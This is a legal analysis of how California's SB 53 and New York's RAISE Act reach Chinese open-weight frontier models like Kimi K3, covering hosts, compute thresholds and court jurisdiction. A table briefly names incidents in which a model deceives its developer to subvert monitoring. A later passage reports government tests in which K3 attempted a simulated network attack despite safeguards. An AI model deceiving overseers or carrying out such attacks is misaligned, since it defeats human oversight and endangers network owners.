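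How a state enforced its law could matter as much as the wording. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the Supreme Court struck down Oregon's application of an inheritance law because state judges had used it to pass judgment on communist governments. An attorney general who pursued only Chinese developers, and justified this by criticising the Chinese government, would invite the same objection. A case over a missing transparency report would be much safer if the state treated American companies the same way.

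## Open-weight models published from China

Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it under both laws, and neither law exempts open-weight models. If a Chinese developer released a frontier model that people in California or New York could download, the developer would very probably have to publish a transparency report. The laws have much less effect after release, because the developer can't see most of what happens to the copies and can't take them back.

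### How a release works

The developer of an open-weight model uploads the weights to a public repository, together with a licence and the code needed to run them. Chinese companies mainly use Hugging Face and ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba set up. Other people download the files, run the model on their own machines, fine-tune it, and often publish the altered version. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission on China, reports that most Chinese labs publish their weights. By March 2026, Hugging Face held more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models.

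Moonshot AI opened Kimi K3 to users of its app and API on 16 July 2026 and put the weights on Hugging Face on 27 July. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026). Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* points out that anyone with the hardware can run K3 without dealing with Moonshot. But Moonshot recommends a system with at least 64 accelerators, so the people who run K3 for themselves probably work mostly for companies, universities and cloud providers.

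### Why publishing weights is deployment

Both laws define deploying a model to include letting others use, modify or copy it. A chatbot's customers can only use the model, because they don't have the weights needed to copy it. The definition therefore fits an open release even better than it fits an app. K3's licence lets anyone "use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute" the model, which is close to the statutory wording. The definition does not require a sale, so it doesn't matter that the download is free.

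The exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model could cover a release to a few chosen testers. A developer might also invoke it for an open release, since outsiders find faults in open models and improve them. That argument would be weak for K3, which Moonshot offers for general deployment under a licence that lets anyone sell copies.

Neither law has an exception for open-weight models. The exceptions in the New York State Senate's text cover only academic research at colleges in the state, the research computing consortium Empire AI, and its related institute. Legislators probably did not overlook open-weight models. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the Department of Technology to consider input from "the open-source community" when it reviews the definitions. Both laws also require large developers to describe how they protect "unreleased" weights, which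 suggests the drafters knew that some developers release theirs.

### Where an online release takes place

New York's law requires a connection with the state, and California's probably does too. An open release may involve an uploader in Beijing, servers in several countries and users anywhere, so a court would have to decide which of those locations counts.

One reading is that a developer deploys a model in the place where it uploads the files. If Moonshot's staff uploaded K3 in Beijing, neither law would apply to the release. This test is simple, and the developer always knows where the upload took place. But deploying a model means making it available to someone, and uploading the files is only the first step. Any developer could also easily avoid the laws by sending an employee to another state to start the upload.

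If the test is where the repository is based or stores the files, the RAISE Act could cover almost every major open release, because Hugging Face is an American company long based in New York City. A literal reading arguably supports this, since Hugging Face is itself a third party that receives and copies the model. But a court would more likely treat the site as a channel to the public.

The physical location of the files is a worse test. Large download sites commonly keep copies in several places, and the developer may not know where. New York's list of activities that bring a model under the act also does not include storage. A developer could avoid a test based on the repository by using only ModelScope, even if thousands of New Yorkers downloaded the model there.

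The best answer is that an open-weight model is deployed where the user downloads it, because the definition of "deploy" depends on a third party receiving access. This matches Davis Wright Tremaine's reading of the RAISE Act as a law for developers who make their models available in New York. It also fits the *Kearney* decision, which applied California's privacy law to calls recorded in Georgia.

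New York State Senate's *Section 1525* (2026), which is in the same legal code as the RAISE Act and concerns online platforms with addictive features, treats conduct as wholly outside New York if the user is physically outside the state. The RAISE Act has no such rule. A developer could cite this omission as evidence that legislators chose not to use a test based on the user's location, but it is weak evidence because they wrote no other test for online releases either.

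The transparency report is due no later than the model's release, before the developer can know who will download it. The requirement should therefore apply if people in the state could download the model at release. K3 would meet that test in both states, since its release was open to the public and the licence has no territorial limit.

A developer that wanted to stay outside both laws could try to block downloads from the two states, but it would have trouble controlling later copies. At least one other Hugging Face account has held a set of K3's weight files, with Moonshot AI's model card attached. If a New Yorker could get a model only from a copy posted by someone else, the original developer could fairly argue that it had not deployed the model in New York.

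### Copies operating in New York

That argument might not be enough, because New York's law also covers a model that is "operating" in the state. A downloaded copy can operate there without any further action by its developer.

Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a frontier model only on ModelScope and blocks American users. A hospital in Albany gets a copy from a partner abroad and runs it on its own servers. The developer has not deployed the model in New York, but the model is operating there, so on a literal reading the act applies to it.

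What follows would depend on the duty:

- The developer should not need to file a disclosure statement. That duty depends on a large developer's own activities in the state, and here the hospital operates the model.
- The transparency report was due at release, when the model had no connection with New York. It would be odd if the hospital's later decision put the developer in breach.
- Incident reporting fits better, since the developer could report anything that went wrong after the hospital started using the model.

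A court might avoid these problems by reading "operating" to mean operation by the developer or on its behalf. The text does not contain that limit, but without it a stranger's actions alone could bring a company under New York law.

The word also matters for older models. A developer that published a frontier model's weights in 2026 probably would not need a New York transparency report for that release. But if copies of the model were still running in the state when the act took effect in January 2027, the duty to report incidents could apply to them.

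California's law has no equivalent wording. If the developer did nothing in California and an unrelated party brought the model there, the presumption against applying state law to conduct outside the state would probably protect the developer.

### Duties after the weights are out

A developer can publish a transparency report once and leave it online. The developer needs a new report only when it deploys a new model or a substantially modified version of the old one. Other people's changes do not count as the developer's deployments, so if Qwen were a frontier model, Alibaba would not have to publish reports for the 100,000 derivatives others have made from it.

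A developer's duty to report incidents continues for as long as people use the model. It covers any critical safety incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", with no exception for copies on other people's computers. But only some of the four kinds of incident make sense for a downloaded copy.

| Incident | How well it fits a stranger's copy |
|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Well. The definition includes risks from the developer's deployment of the model, and publishing the weights is deployment. |
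| Death or injury from loss of control | Fairly well. The laws do not specify who must have lost control, though a developer could argue that it gave up control when it published the weights. |
| Death or injury from unauthorised access to the weights, or from their modification or theft | Poorly. The licence normally authorises everyone to download and change them. |
| The model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | Very poorly. A copy on someone else's server is normally outside the developer's controls and monitoring. |

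Even where an incident qualifies, the developer may never learn of it. When someone else runs the model on their own server, the developer lacks the logs and customer complaints it would get from running an app, and no law requires the operator to report the incident to the developer.

Both states' reporting deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so a developer that does not know about an incident breaks neither law by not reporting it. Neither law expressly requires developers to monitor downloaded copies of their models. New York's 72-hour deadline can start from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which gives the developer less room to ignore reports of one. If a developer read a credible newspaper story that one of its models had carried out a deadly cyberattack, the 72 hours might well begin.

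Members of the public can also report incidents to the states. An official who received such a report could pass the facts to the developer, which would then find it hard to deny knowing about them.

Governor Hochul's memorandum on signing the original RAISE Act in December 2025 described an agreement about incidents involving a model that an "unaffiliated third party" had modified. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* quotes the memorandum. A developer's report on such an incident "may describe limitations on the frontier developer's knowledge". This seems to imply that developers would sometimes have to report incidents in models that outsiders had changed, although the memorandum's words "if any" leave open when.

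The amended act has no such provision. This probably changes little in practice, since the report needs only a short, plain statement of what happened, and a developer can still explain what it doesn't know. It matters more whether a modified copy is still one of the developer's own frontier models. The memorandum supports the view that a lightly fine-tuned copy is. If someone had retrained the model so heavily that little of its original behaviour remained, the original developer would have a better case that it didn't have to report the incident.

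Reporting an incident also doesn't prevent the next one. The developer of a hosted model can suspend an account, add safeguards or shut the service down. If the developer of an open-weight model removes its own download page, existing copies keep working. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this makes checks before release especially important. It also gives the usual defence of open release, that more researchers can examine the model and find its vulnerabilities.

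Both laws let the developer decide whether to publish a model. A large frontier developer must consider its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to deploy, and must then follow its own framework. For an open-weight model, a useful assessment would include tests with the safeguards removed, because users can often remove them by fine-tuning, but neither law specifically requires such tests.

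### Kimi K3's documents as an example

K3 shows how close a Chinese developer's ordinary release documents already come to meeting the legal requirements. K3 itself may fall outside both laws, because training it probably took a little over a fifth of the threshold compute.

The table compares Moonshot AI's model card and release page with the seven items that SB 53 requires of every frontier developer. New York's law lists the same seven items.

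| Required item | What the documents contain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's website | The card links to Moonshot's site, and the release page is on the Kimi site | Met |
| A way to contact the developer | The card gives a support email address | Met |
| Release date | The release page introduces K3 "today" and promises the weights by 27 July 2026; the card has no date | Partly met |
| Languages supported | Neither document lists them | Missing |
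| Types of output | The card lists "Text, Image" without separating input from output | Unclear |
| Intended uses | Both describe long coding tasks, knowledge work and reasoning | Met |
| Restrictions or conditions on use | The card links to the K3 licence | Probably met |

Moonshot could fill the gaps by adding three lines with the launch date, a list of languages and the types of output. The format is probably acceptable, because both laws allow the information to be part of a model card. A regulator might object that the items are split between two documents, or that the card is on Hugging Face rather than Moonshot's own website. Copying everything onto the release page would answer both objections.

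Timing is a bigger problem because the report is due by the first deployment, which for K3 was the app and API launch on 16 July. The model card seems to have appeared with the weights on 27 July. Shortly before then, Hugging Face's *Upcoming release* (2026) showed a countdown and a brief description. If K3 had been a frontier model, any item that appeared only in the card would have been 11 days late.

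**The licence.** K3's licence has few limits on use for Moonshot to disclose. The main conditions in the text from Moonshot AI are these:

- Users must keep the copyright notice and obey applicable law.
- A company that sells direct access to language models must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3, if the company and its affiliates earned more than $20 million in any 12 months.
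- A commercial product must prominently display the name "Kimi K3" if it has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

Internal use is exempt from the second and third conditions. The licence requires users to obey the law, but it does not list banned uses, such as weapons or cyberattacks, or require users to tell Moonshot about accidents. People who use the Kimi app agree to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026), but people who download the weights do not have to.

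Moonshot could use the agreements with large sellers to require them to report serious incidents within a day or two, which would help it meet New York's deadline. The licence creates no such reporting channel with a company that runs K3 only for its own staff.

Moonshot's documents are much further from meeting the requirements for the fuller transparency report, which apply to large developers. Neither the model card nor the release page summarises any of the four added items: catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators, and other steps under a frontier AI framework. Moonshot warns on the release page that K3 can be too proactive and make unexpected decisions for the user, but presents this as a product quality problem.

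Moonshot AI's technical report, published on 27 July, comes closer on the first two items because it includes a cybersecurity evaluation. According to a summary of the report, K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. But it failed to produce a working exploit in 75% of the tests that involved gaining higher privileges through an operating system's kernel. These results are relevant to the risk of cyberattacks but would not be enough alone, since the law requires summaries of assessments made under a published framework, and catastrophic risk also includes weapons and loss of control.

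The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested K3 by asking it to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The two organizations published these results on 23 July, a week after the app launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights.

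Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes further tests on a copy that the security company ran itself. Open weights allow such tests without the developer's help, and a state could commission them too. But independent tests would not relieve a large frontier developer of its own duty to explain, by the time it first deployed the model, how far outside evaluators took part in its assessments.

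## American companies that host or build on Chinese models

Many Americans use a Chinese model through an American company that runs it or builds it into a product, and never deal with the company that trained it. Neither law puts duties on that American company unless it has trained a frontier model itself. A company that trains a Chinese model further could become a frontier developer, but the text better supports counting only the computing power the company itself used.

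### How much American companies use Chinese models

Gordon reports that in one week of July 2026, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that US companies used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. The share across the whole economy is almost certainly lower, because OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, and a large company that contracts directly with OpenAI or Anthropic has little reason to use it.

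Downloads are another rough measure of American use of Chinese models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on that use. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report attributes 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year to Chinese models. But a download doesn't show that anyone in the United States runs the model.

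Spending is a worse guide to how much companies use Chinese models, because they can use open weights heavily without paying the developer. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash both told the committees they had paid no Chinese developer.

Price explains much of the demand. Gordon gives the price of a million output tokens as $50 for Anthropic's Fable, $15 for Kimi K3, $4.40 for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and about $0.87 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Quality matters too. *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (2026), from the Bank of Finland institute BOFIT, reports that four of the five best open-weight models in August 2026 were Chinese. The cost of a transparency report is trivial compared with these price differences, so making Chinese developers comply with the state laws would probably change few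 customers' choices.

### Hosts, users and modifiers

A host runs another developer's model on its own servers and sells access to it. Amazon does this through a service called Bedrock, where it has added Chinese models in stages:

- In October 2025 it began serving DeepSeek-V3.1 and several Qwen3 models from data centres in Ohio, according to AWS's *DeepSeek, OpenAI, and Qwen models available in Amazon Bedrock in additional Regions* (2025).
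- In December it added MiniMax M2, Kimi K2 Thinking and two more Qwen3 models, which AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models* (2025) lists.
- In February 2026 it added DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.1, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 Coder Next and two versions of Z.ai's GLM 4.7, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026).
- On 21 September it added Kimi K3, as 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, reports.

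Microsoft's customers can use Moonshot's K3 through Fireworks AI, a specialist host that sells access on Microsoft's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). The model reaches these customers through two American companies, Fireworks and Microsoft.

Kimi K3's licence requires large hosts to make a separate agreement with Moonshot, whereas K2's, as Willison notes, only required large commercial products to display the model's name. *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (China Economic Review, 2026), which summarises a Reuters story, reports that in August 2026 Moonshot was asking the three companies for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. Amazon's deal gives Moonshot a usage-based share, and 吕 reports that Moonshot is pursuing similar deals with other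 foreign clouds.

Airbnb is a user, meaning a company that puts someone else's model into its own product. It runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS. DoorDash told the committees that it had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that had each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations.

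Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, trained its flagship model, Composer 2, starting from one of the Kimi models made by the Chinese company Moonshot. According to IANS's account of the House report, this became public only after an independent developer identified the base model.

Users and modifiers differ only in degree, since Airbnb also fine-tunes its models. But ordinary fine-tuning takes very little compute. Training Qwen3-235B on another billion tokens, for example, would take about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, roughly a millionth of the threshold.

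### Why hosts and users usually have no duties

A host clearly deploys a model in the statutory sense, because it makes the model available to others. But both laws place duties on the company that trained the model, so deployment alone does not create any. Amazon does not become K3's developer by running it, and Airbnb does not become Qwen's developer by building it into a help desk.

A host can still affect whether the RAISE Act covers the model, because section 1425 does not specify who must deploy it in New York. If Amazon sold New Yorkers access to a Chinese frontier model, the model would be deployed in the state even if Amazon ran it in Ohio and the developer refused American customers. The developer would still have to meet the Act's duties. If it took a share of Amazon's revenue, it would have difficulty arguing that it had no part in those sales.

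The transparency report clause might cover the largest cloud providers when they host Chinese models. It applies when a frontier developer deploys "a new frontier model" and doesn't specify that the model must be the developer's own, whereas the incident clause covers only "its frontier models". Google is very probably a frontier developer because of its Gemini models. If it sold access to a Chinese frontier model, a regulator could argue that it had to publish a report on that model.

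That argument would probably fail. A model is arguably no longer "new" once its developer has released it. A large developer's report must summarise risk assessments made under its framework, which covers only the developer's own models. Oddly, the argument would also require Google to report on a model that Fireworks could sell without reporting on it.

Giving duties only to developers works badly for incident reporting. AWS runs Bedrock's models entirely on its own infrastructure and does not share customers' content with the models' developers, so Airbnb guests' messages are not sent to Hangzhou. But if a customer used a Chinese frontier model on Bedrock in a serious cyberattack, Amazon might have the evidence and no duty to report it.

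### Whose compute counts when a company trains a model further

Both laws measure compute twice, first to decide whether a model is a frontier model and then to decide whether a person is a frontier developer. The model's total includes compute used for changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Whether someone is a frontier developer depends on whether "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold.

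Suppose a Chinese company trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights. An American company downloads them and adds 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. The finished model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, but neither company used that many.

| | If the original developer's compute counts | If only the modifier's own compute counts |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese company's total | 9 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 |
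| American company's total | 1.1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Frontier developer | The American company | Neither company |

One argument for adding the two amounts together is that the phrase "a preceding foundation model" does not require the earlier model to be the modifier's own. The definition of "frontier developer" also refers back to the specifications for a frontier model, so a regulator could argue that both use the same counting method. Adding the amounts fits the laws' purpose, because a model's dangers depend on what it can do, not on how many companies paid for its training. If the amounts are counted separately and neither crosses the threshold, a frontier model can reach the public with no one responsible for reporting on it.

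Cooley advises companies that materially modify frontier models to check whether the RAISE Act covers them. This is sensible, but it leaves open whose compute counts toward the Act's threshold.

The case for counting only the modifier's own compute rests on the words "the person has used". In the example, the American company used its own chips for 2 × 10^25 operations. It is a stretch to say it also used the computers on which another developer trained the base model months earlier. If the model's total compute were enough, the definition could have covered anyone who trained a frontier model.

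A regulator could reply that the phrase is there to cover training runs still in progress. That explains "intends to use" well, but the drafters could have covered unfinished runs without tying the compute to a particular person.

The consequences also favour counting only the modifier's own compute. Suppose ByteDance published the weights of a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. If the original compute counted, a two-person start-up that fine-tuned the model for an afternoon would become a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. California's legislature said it wanted to avoid this kind of burden on small companies. A court could limit the problem by ignoring trivial changes, since the clause refers to "material modifications", but the laws give no measure of what is material.

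The text better supports counting only the computing power the modifier used, although a court that gave more weight to the laws' purpose could decide otherwise. Under this reading, the modified model in the example is a frontier model without a frontier developer. New York's wording on groups acting in concert would not close this gap, because a company that simply downloads public weights is not acting in concert with their publisher. New York's office could try to settle the point by rule, while California would probably need a court ruling or an amendment.

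Few companies are close enough to the threshold for the choice to matter yet. At the chip prices and efficiencies that Denain and Wu assume, adding 2 × 10^25 operations would cost between $24 million and $112 million. Composer 2 came out before K3, so it started from an older Kimi model. The original K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations. Even if Moonshot's compute counted, Anysphere would have had to add about 9.7 × 10^25 to that base to reach the threshold, more than 30 times what Moonshot had used. A company that started from K3 would need to add about 7.8 × 10^25 if Moonshot's compute counted, and more than 10^26 if it did not.

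Even a frontier developer that modifies another company's model would not have to name that model, because the base model is not among the seven items in a transparency report. If Composer 2 had been a frontier model, Anysphere could have published a complete report without mentioning Moonshot.

### Whether New York can penalise any person who runs an unregistered model

Section 1428(5) of New York's RAISE Act lets the office penalize "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model" partly in New York without a current disclosure statement filed as the section requires. The penalty is $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.

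The act defines "frontier model" and "large frontier developer" but not "large frontier model". The phrase may mean a frontier model made by a large frontier developer, or it may be a drafting mistake. Nothing else in the act distinguishes large frontier models from small ones.

Read literally, subdivision 5 could cover hosts. Its phrase "any person" is broader than "large frontier developer" in subdivision 1 of the same section, and courts usually assume that legislators change wording for a reason. "Deploys" and "operates" also describe what a host does. On this reading, Amazon could owe $1,000 for each day that it sold K3 to New Yorkers if K3 were a frontier model and Moonshot were a large frontier developer that had not filed. Some other laws similarly penalise shops for selling products that their makers failed to register.

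The argument against begins with subdivision 1. It requires a filing only from a large frontier developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Subdivision 5 penalises people who lack a disclosure filed "as required by this section", and the section doesn't require hosts to file one. Its other provisions fit that reading:

- The statement must identify the large frontier developer and its owners, which a host may not know.
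- Only large frontier developers pay a share of the office's costs.
- The office's public list includes only large frontier developers that have filed.

It is also unclear whose disclosure would protect a host. If a host needs its own disclosure, Google could sell K3 freely because it would presumably have registered for Gemini, while Fireworks might be unable to comply because the section provides a filing only for large frontier developers. If a host instead needs Moonshot's disclosure, it would be penalized for Moonshot's failure to file, which it could not correct.

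The literal reading would extend well beyond hosts. A company like Airbnb would "operate" any model it runs in New York for customer support. If legislators had intended a rule that broad, they would probably have written it more clearly, and courts tend to read penalties narrowly when the wording is uncertain.

The narrower reading is therefore better, and subdivision 5 probably does not reach hosts or users. "Any person" could still serve a purpose by covering a large developer's subsidiary, such as a Singapore company that sells the model for its Chinese parent. The office could adopt the wider reading in a rule, but a New York court would not have to defer to the office on the statute's plain meaning.

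The penalty would be small for a cloud company, at most $365,000 in a 365-day year for one missing disclosure. The law would deter the company by making the sale unlawful, which a large company's lawyers would take seriously whatever the penalty.

### Acting on Chinese models through American companies

Under their present laws, California and New York could get information from American companies that host or use Chinese models, but could do little else to regulate the models through them. States may want to regulate through these companies because the companies have offices, staff and bank accounts within a state's reach.

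Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere all gave documents and briefings to the committees conducting the congressional inquiry, and a state attorney general with grounds for an investigation could subpoena similar material. A host knows how many customers it has in the state and how much it pays the developer. It can also test the model, but it could not supply the number of training tokens, which a regulator would need to prove training compute.

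New York's office might try to adopt a rule requiring hosts to report incidents. The clause on additional reporting requirements does not limit them to developers. But the act's other reporting duties and most of the examples in the clause apply to developers, so a court could well decide that a new duty on hosts needs a new law.

The states could also rely on the contracts between hosts and developers. Amazon could require a transparency report from Moonshot as a condition of selling K3, and Moonshot would risk losing revenue if it refused, but neither state can order Amazon to do this under these laws. Federal pressure is likely to matter more to a cloud company. China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the talks came about a month after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against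 Moonshot.

To make hosts responsible, legislators would have to bar them from selling access to a frontier model in the state until its developer had published a transparency report and, in New York, made any required filing. They would also have to define "host". Moonshot AI's licence for K3 has a usable definition, which covers businesses that give others access to a model with "meaningful control over the inputs, parameters, or training data" and excludes products that embed the model in specific features. A similar definition in a statute would cover Amazon and Fireworks but not Airbnb's help desk.

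A host would then need a way to know which models the rule covered. New York's list of registered developers would not be enough, since a company may be missing from it only because it has no duty to file. The law could let a host rely on the developer's written statement of training compute, unless the host had reason to think the statement was false. It could also require the host, as the company most likely to have the evidence, to report incidents to the state and pass the details to the developer.

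An amendment covering companies that modify models would need to specify whose compute counts and require the transparency report to name the base model. The House committees have recommended similar federal measures, including a standard for tracing where models come from and an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Without such a rule, a state might not know that an American product contained a Chinese model.

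A duty on hosts would be most effective for the largest models. Few companies have the hardware to run K3 themselves, and a Chinese model above the threshold would probably need at least as much, so most business customers would need a host. The duty would have to cover models from every country, to avoid a constitutional challenge over foreign commerce and because a host's duty should not depend on where the developer is based.

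Hosts might drop a model rather than press its developer for documents. Fewer of the state's residents would then use the unreported model, but the state would have no more information about it. Many customers could manage without the model. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace Chinese models in most of its uses almost immediately, although replacing one that it had built into a larger system could take six months. A company with enough hardware could also download the weights and run the model for its own staff, which a rule for hosts would not cover.

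## Suing a Chinese developer in a state court

A California or New York court could very probably hear a case against a Chinese developer that sells its model to the state's residents. Its power over a developer that only publishes free weights is doubtful. Even if the court has that power, delivering the court papers to a company with no US presence could take a year, and Chinese law restricts what the company can disclose about its training compute.

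Suppose a large Chinese developer trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, releases it worldwide, and publishes neither a frontier AI framework nor a transparency report, and the state's attorney general sues for a civil penalty. Foreign companies often move lawsuits to federal court on the ground that the two sides are citizens of different places. The developer could not move this case on that ground because a state does not count as a citizen. The case would therefore probably stay in state court, where the state's own precedents matter most.

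### What gives a court power over the developer

A court can hear any claim against a company that is "at home" in its state, which usually means that the company has its legal seat or headquarters there. No Chinese developer is at home in California or New York, and ByteDance's offices do not change that. The attorney general would need specific jurisdiction, which covers only claims connected with what the company did in the state. It has three conditions:

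1. The company deliberately did business in the state or aimed its conduct there.
2. The claim arises out of that conduct or relates to it.
3. It is fair to make the company defend itself there.

The US Supreme Court explained the second condition in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana* (2021), which concerned Ford cars that had crashed in Montana and Minnesota. Ford argued that nothing it did in those states had caused the claims, because it had designed, built and first sold the cars elsewhere. The Court held that a strict causal link was unnecessary. Ford advertised, sold and serviced cars in both states, and the crashes injured people there, so the claims related to its business in those states.

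A lawsuit over a missing transparency report should meet this condition if the developer sells the model in the state, even though no accident is involved. The developer must publish the report because it makes the model available, which it does through those sales.

The same reasoning limits what the state can sue over. In *Bristol-Myers Squibb v. Superior Court* (2017), the Supreme Court held that California courts could not hear claims by people from other states who had neither bought nor used the company's drug in California. Similarly, California probably could not sue a developer over an unreleased model used only in Beijing just because the developer sells an older model in Los Angeles.

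In *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (Wardlaw, Collins and colleagues, 2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, rejected an argument online companies have often made, that they aim at no state in particular because they serve the whole country. Briskin bought athletic wear on his phone in California. He alleged that Shopify, a Canadian company that processed the payment, put tracking software on the phone, collected his data and used it to build a profile for sale. Shopify pointed out that only 8% of its merchants were in California. The majority replied that a company can aim at a state without treating it differently from others. Otherwise, the majority reasoned, a business could direct its activities at all 50 states and escape this kind of jurisdiction in each.

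*Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* (Goldman, 2025) criticises the ruling, which overruled several earlier decisions. One judge dissented, arguing that Shopify had not expressly aimed its conduct at California. The ruling is persuasive in California's state courts but does not bind them. The state's jurisdiction statute goes as far as the US Constitution allows, so those courts would apply the same constitutional test.

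The third condition should rarely protect a developer that sells in the state. In *Asahi Metal v. Superior Court* (1987), the Supreme Court held that California could not reasonably make a Japanese company defend a claim brought by a Taiwanese company. California had little interest in that dispute, but a state has a strong interest in a suit by its attorney general to enforce its own safety law.

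### Subscriptions compared with free weights

Selling subscriptions to a state's residents is a strong contact with the state, because the developer knows from billing addresses where its customers are and charges them every month. A free chatbot app is nearly as strong a contact if the company collects users' data for its own commercial purposes, as Shopify allegedly did. The main complication is that a subsidiary in Singapore may sign the contracts. The state would then have to show that the parent dealt with residents itself or directed the subsidiary to do so.

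A developer that only uploads weights to a public repository has no account with the people who download them and may not know which state they are in. *Briskin* kept the older rule that a passive website does not create jurisdiction in a state just because people there can open it. The opinion also discusses an earlier case in which the court required an online seller to have some control over where its products went, and a developer has almost no control over where copies of its open weights go.

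The California Supreme Court decided a case with similar facts in *Pavlovich v. Superior Court* (2002). A student in Indiana had helped run a website that posted code for unlocking encrypted DVDs. The court held, 4–3, that California courts could not hear the case against him, even though he knew the code might harm the state's film industry. A Chinese developer that posted weights for free would rely heavily on that decision. The state could answer that the student had no business in California, while a company may publish weights to attract customers for its paid services.

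The developer's position is weaker if it earns money from copies of its model, as Moonshot does from Amazon's sales of K3. If a developer agreed to share revenue with a California host, the state could argue that the developer was selling its model in California through that host, which would be a considerably stronger argument than one based on downloads alone.

An open release can therefore count as deployment under the California statute if people in the state receive the model, without giving a California court power over the developer. Under the Constitution, that power depends on what the developer itself did to reach them.

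### New York's narrower statute

New York's long-arm statute gives its courts less jurisdiction over out-of-state defendants than the Constitution allows. The most useful provision, section 302(a)(1), covers a company that "transacts any business within the state" or contracts anywhere to supply goods or services in New York. The claim must also arise from that business, meaning the two must be substantially related.

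Selling subscriptions to New York customers should satisfy the provision. In *American Girl v. Zembrka* (2024), the federal appeals court for New York applied it to a Chinese seller of counterfeit dolls whose website had taken orders and payments from New York customers, although the seller never delivered the goods. A claim under New York's RAISE Act would also arise from the developer's subscription sales, because the Act's duties depend on offering the model in the state.

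A federal court in New York took a stricter view of jurisdiction over a parent company in August 2025. In *Ziboukh v. Whaleco, Inc* (FindLaw), Temu users brought a class action against the shopping app's operator and its parent, PDD Holdings. The judge found the evidence showed that PDD targeted the United States as a whole, "which incidentally includes New York". PDD's Nasdaq listing did not help the users because their privacy claims were unrelated to it. However, the judge kept PDD in the case and let the users seek more evidence about its ties to the state.

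A Chinese parent that leaves all American sales to a subsidiary would probably raise the same objection to a suit by a state attorney general. The objection would be weaker if the developer sold directly, because the state could point to the developer's own customers in New York.

New York has one argument for jurisdiction over developers who release weights for free that California lacks, because Hugging Face has long been based in New York City. In *Licci v. Lebanese Canadian Bank* (2012), New York's highest court held that a foreign bank transacted business in the state by repeatedly transferring money through an account at a New York bank, and that the claims arose from those transfers. A developer that repeatedly publishes models through Hugging Face arguably does something similar. But the bank chose to move money through New York, whereas a developer uses a global website and may not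 know or care where its owner is based. The argument is reasonable but would probably need more support, such as payments from New York customers.

### How TikTok, Temu and DeepSeek have fared

States have already sued Chinese technology companies many times, mostly under consumer protection laws. The table gives the main results.

| Company and state | Stage reached | Ruling on jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
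| TikTok, Iowa | State supreme court ruled in January 2026 | Upheld over TikTok and ByteDance companies, which had continuing contracts with residents and earned money from their data |
| TikTok, Indiana | State supreme court declined review in June 2025; suits continue | Upheld over TikTok Inc.; ByteDance's dismissal stands |
| TikTok, Nevada | State supreme court ruled in 2025 | Upheld because TikTok served residents and profited from their data |
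| TikTok, Kentucky | Motion to dismiss failed in February 2026 | Upheld because of design, marketing and commercial conduct directed at residents |
| TikTok, Minnesota | Motion to dismiss failed in March 2026 | Upheld |
| Temu, Texas | Settlement in October 2026 | Temu accepted the terms without a contested ruling |
| DeepSeek, Texas | Investigation opened in February 2025 | None |

*State of Iowa ex rel. Attorney General Brenna Bird v. TikTok, Inc* (McDermott, 2026) is the closest guide to a suit against a developer. Iowa alleged that TikTok had misled parents by obtaining a "12+" age rating on Apple's app store. TikTok replied that it had filled in Apple's questionnaire outside Iowa and that Iowa users had chosen to download the app. Justice McDermott wrote for a unanimous court that TikTok had gone well beyond making an app available. It had agreements with hundreds of thousands of Iowans,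 collected their data, and used their locations to sell advertising. The state's claims related to that business because the rating had helped attract those users.

*Ford* does not require the in-state business to have caused the violation, so it matters less that, as an AI developer could fairly point out, a missing transparency report is not why people subscribe to a chatbot.

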